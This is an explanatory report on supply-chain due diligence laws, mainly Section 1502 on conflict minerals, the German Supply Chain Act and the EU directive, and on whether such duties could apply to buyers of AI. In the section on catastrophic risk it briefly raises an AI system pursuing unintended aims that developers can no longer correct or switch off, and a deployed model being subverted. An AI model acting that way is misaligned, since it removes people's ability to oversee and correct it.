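# Supply-chain due diligence laws as a model for choosing AI vendors

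## Why buyers are asked to answer for their suppliers

Supply-chain due diligence laws make companies look into the harm their suppliers do to people or the environment. The US Congress passed the first of the current generation in 2010, for minerals from Central Africa, and France, Germany and the European Union followed with broader duties. Due diligence here means continually finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harm connected with a company's business. Such harm is usually called an "adverse impact", which can be actual or potential.

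An organisation that buys artificial intelligence is in a partly similar position to a company that buys tin or T-shirts, because it pays a supplier whose conduct it does not control and can only partly see. Often that supplier, or a company further up the chain, is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If the developer is careless, the people harmed may have no connection with the sale. Whether lawmakers or buyers could borrow the due diligence duty from supply-chain laws for AI depends on what problem that duty addresses, and how.

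### Harm out of the regulator's reach

In *Protect, Respect and Remedy* (2008), the political scientist John Ruggie, UN special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, traced corporate abuses to "governance gaps", now the usual name for the problem. He argued that economic activity had outgrown societies' capacity to manage its consequences.

The state where the factory or mine stands may lack the means to enforce its own laws, or may hold back because it competes with its neighbours for investment. Treaties can also constrain it. Ruggie counted more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, under which foreign investors can take a government to arbitration over losses from new social or environmental standards. A European mining company had used one to challenge South Africa's black economic empowerment laws. The state where the buyer has its headquarters hesitates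 because the limits on laws with effect abroad are unclear and companies might move away.

Under company law, a parent company is generally not liable for its subsidiary's wrongs, even if it is the sole shareholder. A buyer is even further removed from its supplier, because the law treats them as unrelated parties even when the buyer has no other source. A clothing brand can therefore keep a factory in business by buying its entire output without being liable for how the factory treats its workers. A later report to the UN Human Rights Council noted that many national legal systems focus mainly on conduct and harm within their own territory, while supply chains cross borders.

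Ruggie's survey of the worst allegations found them mostly in poor countries that were in or just out of armed conflict, where corruption was high and the rule of law weak. A companion UN study found harm outside those settings as well.

The case for making buyers answer for their suppliers is that buyers are within reach of a working legal system and their money helps sustain the suppliers' conduct. They can also ask questions and set conditions that a foreign labour inspector cannot. Unlike goodwill, a law imposes the same cost on competing buyers. Ruggie thought competition might constrain states and firms too much for any of them to close the gaps alone.

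### From one law on minerals to a general duty

The main steps are these:

- **2010.** The US Congress passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a provision in a financial reform law. It makes companies that file reports with the US securities regulator disclose their use of conflict minerals: tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, whose trade has financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.
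- **2011.** The UN Human Rights Council endorsed Ruggie's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law.
- **2017.** France passed its duty of vigilance law, which obliges very large companies to plan against serious harm in their supply chains. The EU adopted its Conflict Minerals Regulation, for importers of the same four minerals.
- **2021.** Germany passed its Supply Chain Act, on human rights and certain environmental harms.
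- **2024.** The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive entered into force, with a general duty for large companies.
- **2025 and 2026.** The EU postponed the directive and then cut it back.

Most of the vocabulary of supply-chain due diligence comes from *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011). An earlier UN draft would have given companies the same range of human rights duties as states, directly under international law, but business and advocacy groups fought over it and few governments backed it. The Guiding Principles give states and companies different roles. States must protect people against abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. Companies have this responsibility whether or not the state fulfills its own. It also extends to harm "directly linked" to a company's operations, products or services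 by a business relationship, even if the company did not contribute to the harm. What the company should then do depends on its involvement and its leverage, meaning its ability to change the supplier's conduct.

The duty applies to customers because of that extension to business relationships, which is also the part that governments and companies have fought over most recently. The European Commission proposed cuts to the directive in February 2025, and the Council of the EU approved the final version a year later in the name of competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Reporting and due diligence obligations*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's running record of the law, *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)*, reports that the amendments took effect on 18 March 2026 and reduced the directive's scope by about 70%. By one count, 1,447 corporate groups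 are still covered, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU. Lawmakers also dropped the requirement that every member state let victims sue, though Rühl's *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026) argues that states should allow such claims anyway. The core duty survived, and its reach across the whole supply chain is largely intact. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write it into national law.

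Pressure on what remains of the directive comes largely from abroad. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), American business groups described the directive as a threat to the US economy and US sovereignty. Abdulla's *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (2026) reported in August that the US government wants the EU to confine the directive to European firms. China has restricted the release of supply-chain information that the directive requires companies to collect, according to García Esteban's *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (2026). In 2008, Ruggie gave such conflicts over reach abroad as a reason for home states' reluctance.

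Other governments are moving the opposite way. In *Responsible Business Conduct*, the British trade minister, Sarwar (2026), told Parliament on 4 November that the government would legislate to require companies with a turnover above £350 million to carry out human rights due diligence. In *How Will Human Rights Due Diligence Laws Change Company Practice?*, Howitt (2026) reported from a UN forum later that month that Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand had initiatives under way and that Switzerland was in the final assessment of its own.

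### The six steps

The Guiding Principles describe a cycle of four activities: assess the harm, act on it, track the results, and communicate. The working manual for this process is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. The manual adds a policy step before the four activities and a remedy step after them. The table applies all six steps to an imagined hospital group that buys rubber gloves.

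| OECD step | Example from the purchase of gloves |
|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | The board adopts a rule against forced labour and writes it into supply contracts. |
| 2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts | The purchasing team learns that recruiters charge migrant workers at one factory fees that trap them in debt. |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate the impacts | The factory agrees to drop those recruiters by a fixed date, and the hospital group stops placing the rush orders that drove the hiring. |
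| 4. Track implementation and results | Six months later an outside interviewer asks new workers whether they paid a fee. |
| 5. Communicate how the company addresses the impacts | The hospital group publishes what it found and what has changed. |
| 6. Provide for or cooperate in remediation | The factory repays the fees, and the hospital group bears a share because its rush orders contributed. |

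Companies rarely have the staff to do this for every supplier, so the OECD lets them start where harm is most severe and most likely. For human rights, severity matters more than likelihood, and a harm counts as severe if, for example, delay would make it impossible to repair. Ending the relationship, which the OECD calls disengagement, is mainly a last resort for when attempts at improvement have failed or have no prospect of success, though very severe harm can also justify it. Even when a buyer does due diligence, the factory remains responsible for its own conduct, and governments for theirs.

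A company could carry out most of these steps and document them well while little changed at the factory. This long-standing worry persists. Howitt reported that speakers at the 2026 UN forum praised companies for building awareness and a common language but doubted how far the process had improved the lives of workers and communities.

### Disclosing, acting and blocking

Governments have used three different tools, and only some of them involve the full set of steps.

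The lightest requirement is disclosure. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with an annual turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement on what they do about slavery in their supply chains. As passed, the Act let a company comply by stating that it had taken no steps. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, has pointed out that the OECD's guidance goes much further. Disclosure depends on investors, journalists and customers reacting to what they learn, and Section 1502 relies mainly on the same reaction. The British government now calls its own framework fragmented and too reliant on voluntary action and reporting, and this criticism is a large part of Sarwar's case for a new law.

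The French and German laws and the EU directive go further by requiring a company that finds a serious risk to act on it. An authority or a court can examine whether the company did enough.

Border measures apply to the goods themselves, so customs officers can stop a shipment regardless of what the importer knew or tried to prevent. The United States has barred imports made with forced labour since the Tariff Act of 1930, and the EU adopted a ban in 2024. In the UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026), the chair of the Commons business committee complained that Britain's defences were weaker than the EU's. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada contains a narrower measure, which lets a government suspend tariff preferences for a single factory that denies workers the right to organise. García Esteban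 recommends this measure as a template.

Little of the border enforcement used for goods transfers to AI, because customers normally reach a model over the internet rather than importing it through customs. A government can forbid the sale of a service, but it would need powers other than customs enforcement. Disclosure requirements and duties to act are closer models for an AI buyer.

### What an AI buyer buys, and from whom

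An insurer that uses AI software to summarise claims relies on several companies. A chipmaker such as Nvidia designs the processors. A cloud provider installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. A frontier developer uses that power to train and run a model. The insurer can buy access to the model directly from the developer or through a reseller, such as a cloud provider or a software company that has built the model into its own product. The company that sells the insurer access is the AI vendor, and the insurer is the AI buyer.

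The insurer buys a service. It sends in a claim, receives a summary, and pays by volume or by subscription. The model stays on servers that others control, and the developer can alter or withdraw it. However, if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, sometimes without paying the developer.

The OECD (2026) drew a similar map in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, with three groups of companies:

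- suppliers of inputs, among them data, chips, cloud computing and capital
- companies that design, build, test, deploy or operate AI systems
- companies that use AI in their own operations, products or services, in any sector

The groups overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains frontier models and uses them in its own products. The groups also leave out the start of the supply chain, because separate OECD guidance covers the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components. The tantalum in an AI server is therefore part of the older debate about minerals, not the newer one about the conduct of companies that train AI models.

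The guidance is voluntary, but all OECD members, 17 other governments and the EU back it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a commentary on the organisation's website. It includes ordinary buyers among the companies that should carry out due diligence, but those whose AI systems carry no significant risk may do little and put their effort elsewhere.

The OECD largely leaves each company to decide which risks count as significant. It chose what it calls a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text would not become outdated. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, called the failure to identify AI's risks to people and the environment a serious gap. The commentary on the OECD's website does give examples: low pay and distress among the workers who label training data, the energy and water that data centres use, leaks of personal data,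 deepfakes and misinformation. A buyer can find most of these with methods that would also work for checking a glove supplier. None of them is the kind of catastrophe that worries many AI researchers.

### Catastrophic risk and the purchase

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI contributes to mass death or a lasting loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, for instance if a model helped someone make and spread a dangerous pathogen. It could also happen if a capable system pursued aims that its developers did not intend and they could no longer correct it or switch it off. In due diligence terms, this is a potential adverse impact of extreme severity and disputed likelihood.

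A purchase might affect that risk through revenue, because customers' fees help pay for the chips and researchers behind the next, more capable model. One buyer contributes little. A company that spends $1 million a year with a developer that earns $20 billion supplies one part in 20,000 of its revenue. It is also unclear whether the purchase raises or lowers the risk, because the same revenue can pay for safety research, and a buyer that leaves may take its money to a less careful rival.

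The signal a purchase sends about demand may matter more than the money paid, because investors and competing developers watch what large customers choose. If customers compare only price and capability, a developer that delays a release for further safety tests loses business to one that does not. If enough customers ask about those tests, it loses less business by delaying. The OECD says that business customers increasingly make AI risk management part of procurement. Even if that is so, they may ask only about risks to themselves.

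Deployment is the stage closest to the buyer's own conduct. A buyer that connects a model to its code, email or payments allows the model to act on them, and allows anyone who subverts the model to do the same. Wide deployment also creates dependence, because an organisation that has rebuilt its work around a model will be slow to switch it off, even when it has reason to.

AI buyers are less directly linked to harm than buyers in the minerals trade, where armed groups took a share of the ore's value by controlling or taxing mines. An AI buyer pays a lawful company for a lawful service, and the harm in question may never occur.

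### Product safety and developer conduct

It is easy to confuse whether an AI product is safe for the buyer's own use with whether the developer's conduct endangers people outside the sale. A hospital that adopts an AI note-taker wants to know whether it invents drug doses, leaks patient records or fails in the middle of a shift. The danger to outsiders depends on whether the developer checks before release if its models could help with biological weapons, whether a thief could copy the weights, and whether the developer would hold back a model that failed its own tests.

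A hospital's gloves can pass every test for leaks and still come from a factory that holds its workers in debt. Due diligence is meant to protect those workers, whereas quality control protects the hospital and its patients. Companies usually use "risk" to mean risk to themselves, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, but the OECD's 2018 guidance uses it to mean the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society. Ruggie likewise allowed companies to include human rights in their ordinary risk management only if they looked beyond material risks to the company itself.

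The comparison with supply-chain law concerns the developer's conduct. Ordinary procurement checks on accuracy, data protection and uptime do not establish whether that conduct is sound, although some evidence is relevant to both. A model that conceals its mistakes from users is a poor product, and it may also be a sign of weak testing at the developer. But the hospital can learn almost nothing from a clean report on the note-taker about the more capable model that the same developer is training now, or about one that the developer uses only in-house.

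## How Section 1502 makes companies disclose

Section 1502 makes manufacturers ask where four metals in their products come from and publish what they learn. Congress left the details to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which set them out in *Conflict Minerals* (2012), a rule that took effect that November. The first reports, covering 2013, were due by 31 May 2014.

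The rule applies to all companies, American or foreign, large or small, that file regular reports with the SEC. It concerns metal from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the countries that border it, such as Rwanda and Uganda. The statute calls all tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold "conflict minerals" wherever they were mined, so the term does not mean that the sale of a particular batch funded a war. Some companies complained that the term carried a stigma, but the SEC kept it because Congress had used it.

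The rule does not ban any purchases. A company could report that its tantalum came from a mine run by a militia, keep buying from that mine, and still comply.

### One electronics maker, three steps

A hypothetical company listed in New York sells handheld barcode scanners. It designs them and chooses the components, and a factory in Malaysia assembles them.

**Is the metal necessary to the product?** The scanner has tantalum in its capacitors, tin in its solder and gold on its contacts. All three count, because the makers added them on purpose and the scanner would not work without them. The rule sets no minimum quantity. The tungsten in the factory's drill bits does not count, because it never becomes part of the scanner.

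The duty also covers companies that "contract to manufacture" a product. Whether a company does so depends on how much influence it has over the product's materials and parts. The scanner company is covered because it chooses the components, but it would not be if it only put its logo on a generic scanner. A supermarket chain that buys 10,000 scanners for its tills has no duty to report on them, because it neither makes them nor has them made. An insurer that buys access to an AI model is in much the same position as the supermarket, so a law with the scope of Section 1502 would not cover it.

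The company must next make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC prescribed no method, but the inquiry must be in good faith and reasonably designed to show whether any of the metal came from the region or from scrap. About 95% of companies survey their suppliers, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A company may rely on the answers if it has reason to believe them. It may not need an answer from every supplier, according to a Deloitte briefing, IAS Plus' *Heads Up — SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals*.

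If the scanner company finds no reason to believe that its metal came from the region, it reports this on a short annual form, Form SD, with a brief account of its inquiry, and can then stop. It can also stop if it reasonably believes that the metal is scrap. If it knows or has reason to believe that newly mined metal may have come from the region, it must go on to the third step. The SEC's first draft would also have required a company to continue if it could not rule out the region. Under the final rule, a company that has asked reasonable questions and seen no warning signs can stop without knowing the origin.

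**Who handled it, and who profited?** Suppose the capacitor supplier names a smelter that buys ore from Rwanda. The scanner company must now carry out due diligence on the metal's source and chain of custody, meaning the succession of firms that held it between the mine and the product. It has to follow a recognised framework where one exists, and in 2012 the SEC knew of only one, the OECD's guidance on minerals. Unless this work shows that the metal came from elsewhere or from scrap, the company must attach a Conflict Minerals Report to its Form SD. As the SEC adopted the rule, the report had to contain:

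- the due diligence measures the company took
- a description of any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'"
- the smelters or refiners, the country of origin, and the company's efforts to locate the mine
- an independent audit

A product is "DRC conflict free" if none of the necessary minerals in it directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the region. A product containing Congolese tantalum can qualify if no armed group profits from the tantalum. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, a company that could not tell whether its product qualified could call it "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit. After that, such products would be classed with those "not found" to be conflict free.

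An executive signs the form, and the company files it by 31 May and posts the information on its website. The SEC first proposed giving these documents a status that carried less legal risk, but then decided to require companies to formally file them, which exposes companies to potential liability for misleading statements.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence in line with the framework, and whether it did what it says it did. The auditor does not have to establish where the tantalum came from. A scanner company whose tantalum purchases had funded a militia could therefore pass if it followed a sound procedure and described it truthfully.

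### How disclosure was supposed to reach the armed groups

Congress wanted to cut armed groups' income and so push them to end the fighting. The rule does not ban any purchase, so that result depends on a series of reactions by other people.

| Intended effect | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Companies trace their metal and publish what they find. | Suppliers know the origin and pass it on. |
| Investors, customers and campaigners put pressure on companies. | They read the reports, can tell good sourcing from bad, and care enough to act. |
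| Companies change what they buy. | They can find mines free of armed groups and will buy there instead of leaving the region. |
| Armed groups lose money and come under pressure to stop fighting. | They cannot sell to other buyers or replace the income. |

The reports had some audience. A group of 49 investors wrote to the SEC during the rulemaking, and Senator Russ Feingold, a co-sponsor, expected the provision to help consumers and investors make better-informed decisions. But readers can compare companies only if their reports differ in substance.

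The SEC saw a problem with the third assumption. Compliance was expensive, and a company could avoid preparing a Conflict Minerals Report by choosing only suppliers that bought their minerals outside the region. The company would appear responsible, but honest Congolese miners would lose a customer. Industry groups and officials from the region warned of a de facto boycott. The Enough Project, a campaign group, replied that Congo's reserves were too large for buyers on world markets to ignore.

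The last assumption is also doubtful. Private companies that do not report to the SEC can buy the same metal without disclosing anything. According to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, the GAO also concluded that armed groups deprived of mineral income would find other money, for example by extorting local residents. SEC commissioner Troy Paredes voted against the rule because the agency had not assessed whether it would help people in Congo or make things worse, an omission that became important in court.

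### The ruling against a compulsory label

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a US business group, challenged the rule. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled partly in its favour in 2014 and reaffirmed the result after a rehearing in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015). By two votes to one, the judges held that the government could not force a company to tell the SEC, or state on its website, that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

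The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts apply two tests to commercial speech. The lenient test applies to some requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, such as the country of origin on a packet of meat. The stricter test requires the government to show that its measure will reduce the harm it targets. The majority held that the lenient test covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, whereas the conflict minerals statement appears in an annual report and on a website. The rule therefore had to pass at least the stricter test, and it failed.

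The judges added that the requirement would fail even if the more lenient precedent applied, for two reasons.

The first was the lack of evidence. The majority accepted that easing the crisis in Congo was a legitimate aim, but called it "entirely unproven" that disclosure would do so by reducing armed groups' revenue. Congress had held no hearings on the likely impact of Section 1502 before passing it, and the SEC had been unable to quantify the benefits. The judges also cited reports that companies were avoiding Congo and that miners were losing work. They concluded only that the government had not met its burden of proof, without claiming to know that the rule would fail.

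The second was the wording. The majority reasoned that minerals do not fight wars, so "conflict free" is a metaphor about moral responsibility. A company might condemn the violence and still deny that it shares the blame, yet the rule would make it "confess blood on its hands". The statute defined the phrase, but the majority did not think that was enough. If it were, the government could define "environmentally sustainable" and then force companies to declare that their products were not.

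Judge Srinivasan dissented, viewing the required phrase as an ordinary factual disclosure. The phrase had a legal definition, and a company could add that it used the words only because the law required them. NAM objected only to the phrase, not to investigating its products or listing those that failed the test. Srinivasan also found it odd that a statement published once a year on a website should face stricter legal scrutiny than the same words printed on every package.

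The dissent argues persuasively that the banned phrase differs little from the permitted facts, but that also shows how narrow the decision was, since it left the duties to investigate and report in place. The ruling suggests that a US law requiring a bank to announce that its AI vendor "has not been found to be safe" would be vulnerable to challenge. A law requiring the bank to name the developer and list the safety documents it had requested and received would be easier to defend, because readers would draw their own conclusions about safety.

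The demand for evidence is harder to avoid by rewording the law. If a court treated an AI disclosure the same way, the government would have to show that the statement would materially reduce the danger, which is difficult when the danger is a catastrophe that has never happened. But the decision binds only some federal courts, and the majority acknowledged that appeals courts disagree about how widely the lenient test applies. The decision also concerns what a company must say about itself, so a government agency could still publish its own assessment of a supplier. Even that proved difficult for minerals. Section 1502 required the Commerce Department to list the world's conflict mineral processing facilities. The department published a list in 2014 but admitted that it could not tell which facilities handled minerals that financed the conflict.

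### What the SEC still enforces

In April 2014, the SEC's staff responded to the first ruling by saying that companies no longer had to use any of the "DRC conflict" labels and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

A lower court entered the final judgment in April 2017 and sent the matter back to the SEC. Four days later, the SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported only on its country-of-origin inquiry, even if the rule also required the third step, due diligence and a Conflict Minerals Report.

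The text of the rule did not change, and a staff statement does not bind the commissioners, who could still act against a company that does not report its due diligence. The commissioners have not settled the matter. In June 2024, their review of the rule was on the SEC's long-term agenda, which meant that action was unlikely within a year.

Most companies continued their due diligence anyway. The GAO estimated that 94% of those that filed in 2023 carried it out. Customer pressure may be one reason, since industry sources said that some companies even report on minerals outside the rule to respond to customers' concerns. Habit may be another, because many companies had been filing for several years by 2017.

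### What compliance costs

The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. NAM had forecast an initial cost of $9.4 billion to $16 billion.

The best-known later estimate is lower than either initial forecast. In its 2015 opinion, the D.C. Circuit cited an August *Wall Street Journal* article reporting a study's estimate that companies had spent about $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance the previous year. If the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014 accounted for the whole total, they averaged about $540,000 and 4,500 hours each, with the hours equal to a year's work for two to three people. The true average for a filer may be lower, because suppliers that answer questionnaires but file nothing also have costs.

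Compliance costs vary widely around the average. One large NAM member reported in 2017 that it spent $2 million a year and needed up to 4.5 full-time staff. That is a small sum for a company of its size, but a smaller manufacturer with a similar number of parts has to ask the same questions with far less revenue to cover the cost. The SEC gave smaller companies extra time for this reason.

### What the reports contain

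The number of companies filing fell every year from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attributed the decline to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business. Industry sources told the GAO that some companies may also have concluded that they were unlikely to be punished for not filing.

The GAO reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. Its estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. After the country-of-origin inquiry, 47% of companies thought that their minerals might have come from the region, 33% could not tell, and 15% had concluded that their minerals came from elsewhere. Most of the rest gave no clear answer. The share reaching some preliminary conclusion had risen from 49% in 2015 to 63%, so companies had become better at the country-of-origin inquiry.

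Of the companies that carried out due diligence, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and 33% said the minerals might have. Only 15% could say whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not.

So no company in the sample reported paying an armed group, even indirectly. Some may have had nothing to report. But a company that suspects a problem can write that it could not determine the source, and investors cannot distinguish it from a careful company that tried and failed. This weakens the public pressure the law relies on.

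The scanner company would find it hard to do better. A manufacturer may deal with about 1,000 suppliers, and electronic parts can pass back and forth between two or three factories before moving on. If the capacitor supplier answers the questionnaire with an accurate list of every smelter it uses for any of its products, the scanner company still can't tell which one processed the tantalum in this scanner. A distributor might refuse to answer because it did not make the part. In the 2023 reports, 43% of companies described incomplete or inaccurate answers as a problem, and 66% mentioned complex supply chains or a lack of information about specific products. Many companies therefore also rely on audits of smelters, where the metal from many mines comes together.

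### The request to end the rule

Under Section 1502, the President can end these duties by certifying to Congress that armed groups are no longer directly involved in, and benefiting from, trade in conflict minerals. The President can also have the requirements revised or waived in the interest of national security.

On 2 June, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, French Hill, and its vice chairman, Bill Huizenga, wrote to President Trump asking him to consider the first and, at a minimum, use the second (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). They argued that the rule had driven American companies out of Central Africa and left its minerals to China, just as the United States was seeking supplies for chips and weapons. They pointed to the peace process between Congo and Rwanda that the United States helped broker in 2025, and to the GAO's finding that the rule had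 not reduced violence in Congo. They also cited the $709 million without mentioning that it was an estimate for a single year. NAM has separately asked the State Department to consider ending the requirement or to support its repeal.

A waiver is easier to justify than termination because it depends on the President's view of national security, while termination requires a finding about armed groups. In June 2024, UN experts reported that armed groups, including the rebel movement M23, still controlled the minerals trade in part of North Kivu, a province in eastern Congo. A peace agreement would not by itself meet the law's condition for termination if such groups were still profiting from the mines.

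No presidential decision on the request had come to light by early December 2026.

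## Duties to act in Germany and the European Union

Section 1502 only makes companies disclose what they find, whereas the French, German and EU laws also make them act on it.

France passed the first law of this kind in 2017. Its duty of vigilance applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, including those of subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, people's health and safety, and the environment. The plan must also cover suppliers and subcontractors with which the company has an established commercial relationship. France set up no regulator to enforce the law, but anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a union or a campaign group, can give the company formal notice and go to court if it still hasn't complied after three months. Victims can claim damages under ordinary liability rules,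 but they have to prove that the company's failure caused their injury. Parliament also approved fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them down because the duties were too vague to punish.

Germany chose nearly the opposite design in 2021, with a regulator that can impose fines, a detailed list of forbidden harms, and no new right for victims to sue. The EU directive of 2024 included both a regulator and an EU-wide right to sue, but lawmakers removed that right in 2026.

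The table compares the German Act with the EU directive. Its EU column follows the consolidated text of *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), which includes the February 2026 cuts known as Omnibus I.

| | German Act, before amendment | EU directive, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover; for non-EU companies, €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
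| Where they must look | Own business and direct suppliers; further up only on specific evidence | The whole upstream chain, starting where harm is most likely and most severe |
| Regular review | Every year | At least every five years |
| Highest fine | 2% of average annual turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' claims | No new right to sue | Left to each member state |
| Applies | Since January 2023 | From 26 July 2029 |

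### The companies covered

The German Act's size threshold is based only on the number of employees, and the Act also covers foreign companies with a large enough branch in Germany. The EU directive also considers turnover, and a company must exceed the thresholds for two consecutive years. Before Omnibus I, the EU thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

Germany must now adapt its law to the directive, and copying the new thresholds would sharply reduce the number of companies it covers. About 5,200 companies have had to report under the German Act each year, according to an opinion attached to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), the federal government's bill to amend it. Another count is lower, at about 4,800. By one estimate, 276 companies would remain under the EU thresholds, or roughly one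 in eighteen. The headline of van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026), an article in the newspaper *taz*, gave a figure of only 150.

These ratios are rough because the bill's cost table lists 2,983 of the 5,200 as foreign companies with only a branch in Germany, and the directive uses different rules to decide which member state supervises a foreign company. Across the EU, the research organisation SOMO counts 2,907 companies above the new thresholds, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

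### How far up the chain companies must look

A hypothetical German maker of work clothes with 6,000 employees in Germany and a turnover of €2 billion is large enough for both laws. It buys finished jackets from a sewing factory in Bangladesh, which buys its yarn from a spinning mill in India.

Under the German Act, the company must analyse the risks in its own business and at the sewing factory, its direct supplier, at least once a year and whenever its situation changes, for example because it starts buying from a new country. It has no routine duty to examine the mill, an indirect supplier with which it has no contract. It must act if it has "substantiated knowledge", meaning actual indications that a violation at the mill is possible, such as a union's report about forced overtime there. The company must then analyse the risk, take preventive measures towards the mill, and draw up a plan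 to prevent or end the violation.

The complaints procedure is meant to supply some of this knowledge. Every covered company must set up a channel for reporting risks and violations that workers at indirect suppliers can also use. A worker at a spinning mill in India who has heard of the German company and trusts the channel can therefore trigger the duty. If nobody complains and nobody investigates, the company does not have to do anything about the mill.

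The directive has no such boundary between direct and indirect suppliers. The company first does a "scoping exercise" across its whole chain to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then assesses those areas in depth. If cotton spinning looks worse than sewing, the company has to start with the mill, even if no one has complained about it. It may begin with direct suppliers only when several areas look equally bad. During the Omnibus I negotiations there was a push to concentrate on direct suppliers, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called the European Parliament's return to a risk-based approach the one remaining positive aspect of Parliament's position.

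Lawmakers did, however, weaken the search requirement. According to a legal analysis by ClientEarth, an environmental law group, companies once had to map their value chain but now only have to scope it. When scoping, they may rely solely on "reasonably available information". The recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which made the cuts, state that this will generally rule out questioning suppliers at that stage.

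Even in the in-depth assessment, the company may ask a supplier only for information it needs. If the supplier has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only if it also cannot reasonably get the information another way. These limits work fairly well for spinning mills in a region that journalists and unions have studied for years, but badly where only the supplier's own staff know about a danger.

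### Effort, results and the last resort

Both laws require the clothing company to do what it reasonably can to stop abuse in its supply chain, and a company that does so has complied even if the abuse continues. German lawyers call this a duty of effort, as opposed to a duty to succeed. How much effort is enough depends on the company's business, its influence over the supplier, its own contribution to the problem, and how severe, reversible and likely the harm is.

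The directive reaches a similar result by requiring "appropriate measures", which must be able to address the harm effectively and be reasonably available to the company. According to the recitals of Omnibus I, a company should not face a penalty for missing an abuse if it searched properly. It may also address the most severe and most likely harms first, without risking a penalty for leaving less significant ones until later.

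Suppose the clothing company learns that the sewing factory locks its fire exits. The German Act requires the company to take action without delay. If it cannot end the violation in the foreseeable future, it needs a plan with a timetable. It can work with the factory on the plan, join other customers to increase its influence, or suspend the relationship while the factory makes changes. The Act requires it to break off the relationship only if the violation is very serious, the plan has failed and no milder measure is left.

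The directive lists the possible measures in more detail:

- a prevention or corrective plan with deadlines and indicators of progress
- a contractual promise from the factory to follow the company's code of conduct, which the company must then verify
- investment in buildings, equipment or production processes
- changes to the company's own purchasing practices, such as delivery times that leave no room for safe working
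- training or affordable credit for a small supplier that could not otherwise afford to comply

An independent third party can do the verification. If the supplier is a small or medium-sized company, the buyer must pay for it, and the contract terms must be fair. These rules partly address the complaint that large companies use standard contracts to pass their duties down the chain.

When such measures fail, the company must stop making new agreements with the factory and, if the law governing the contract allows it, suspend the part of the relationship connected with the harm. The 2024 version of the directive also required termination in severe cases. The suspension now lasts until the factory has dealt with the problem, and the company is supposed to use the pressure the suspension creates. It may keep working with the factory without risking a penalty as long as an improved plan has a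 reasonable chance of success.

The company must also ask whether suspension would do more harm than good. If 2,000 garment workers would lose their wages over a problem that affects a few, it can conclude that the damage from suspending would be "manifestly more severe" and continue to buy. It must be ready to justify this decision to the authority and review it periodically.

### The regulator and its fines

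Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the Act. It can start an inquiry on its own initiative or at the request of an affected person who gives a plausible account of a violation. It can demand documents, enter business premises and order a company to take specific steps.

The most serious offences carry fines of up to €8 million. A company with an average turnover above €400 million can be fined up to 2% of that turnover for failing to remedy a violation in its own business, or for failing to draw up or carry out a plan for a violation at a direct supplier. For the clothing company, that would be up to €40 million. The 2% rule does not cover the same failure concerning the spinning mill, where the company's duty is already weaker. A large enough fine can also exclude a company from public contracts for up to three years, which may matter more than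 the fine to a firm that sells uniforms to police forces.

The directive requires each member state to have an authority that can investigate and impose penalties. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover in every member state. The earlier version required a maximum of at least 5%, which national parliaments could have raised. For the clothing company, the new maximum is €60 million.

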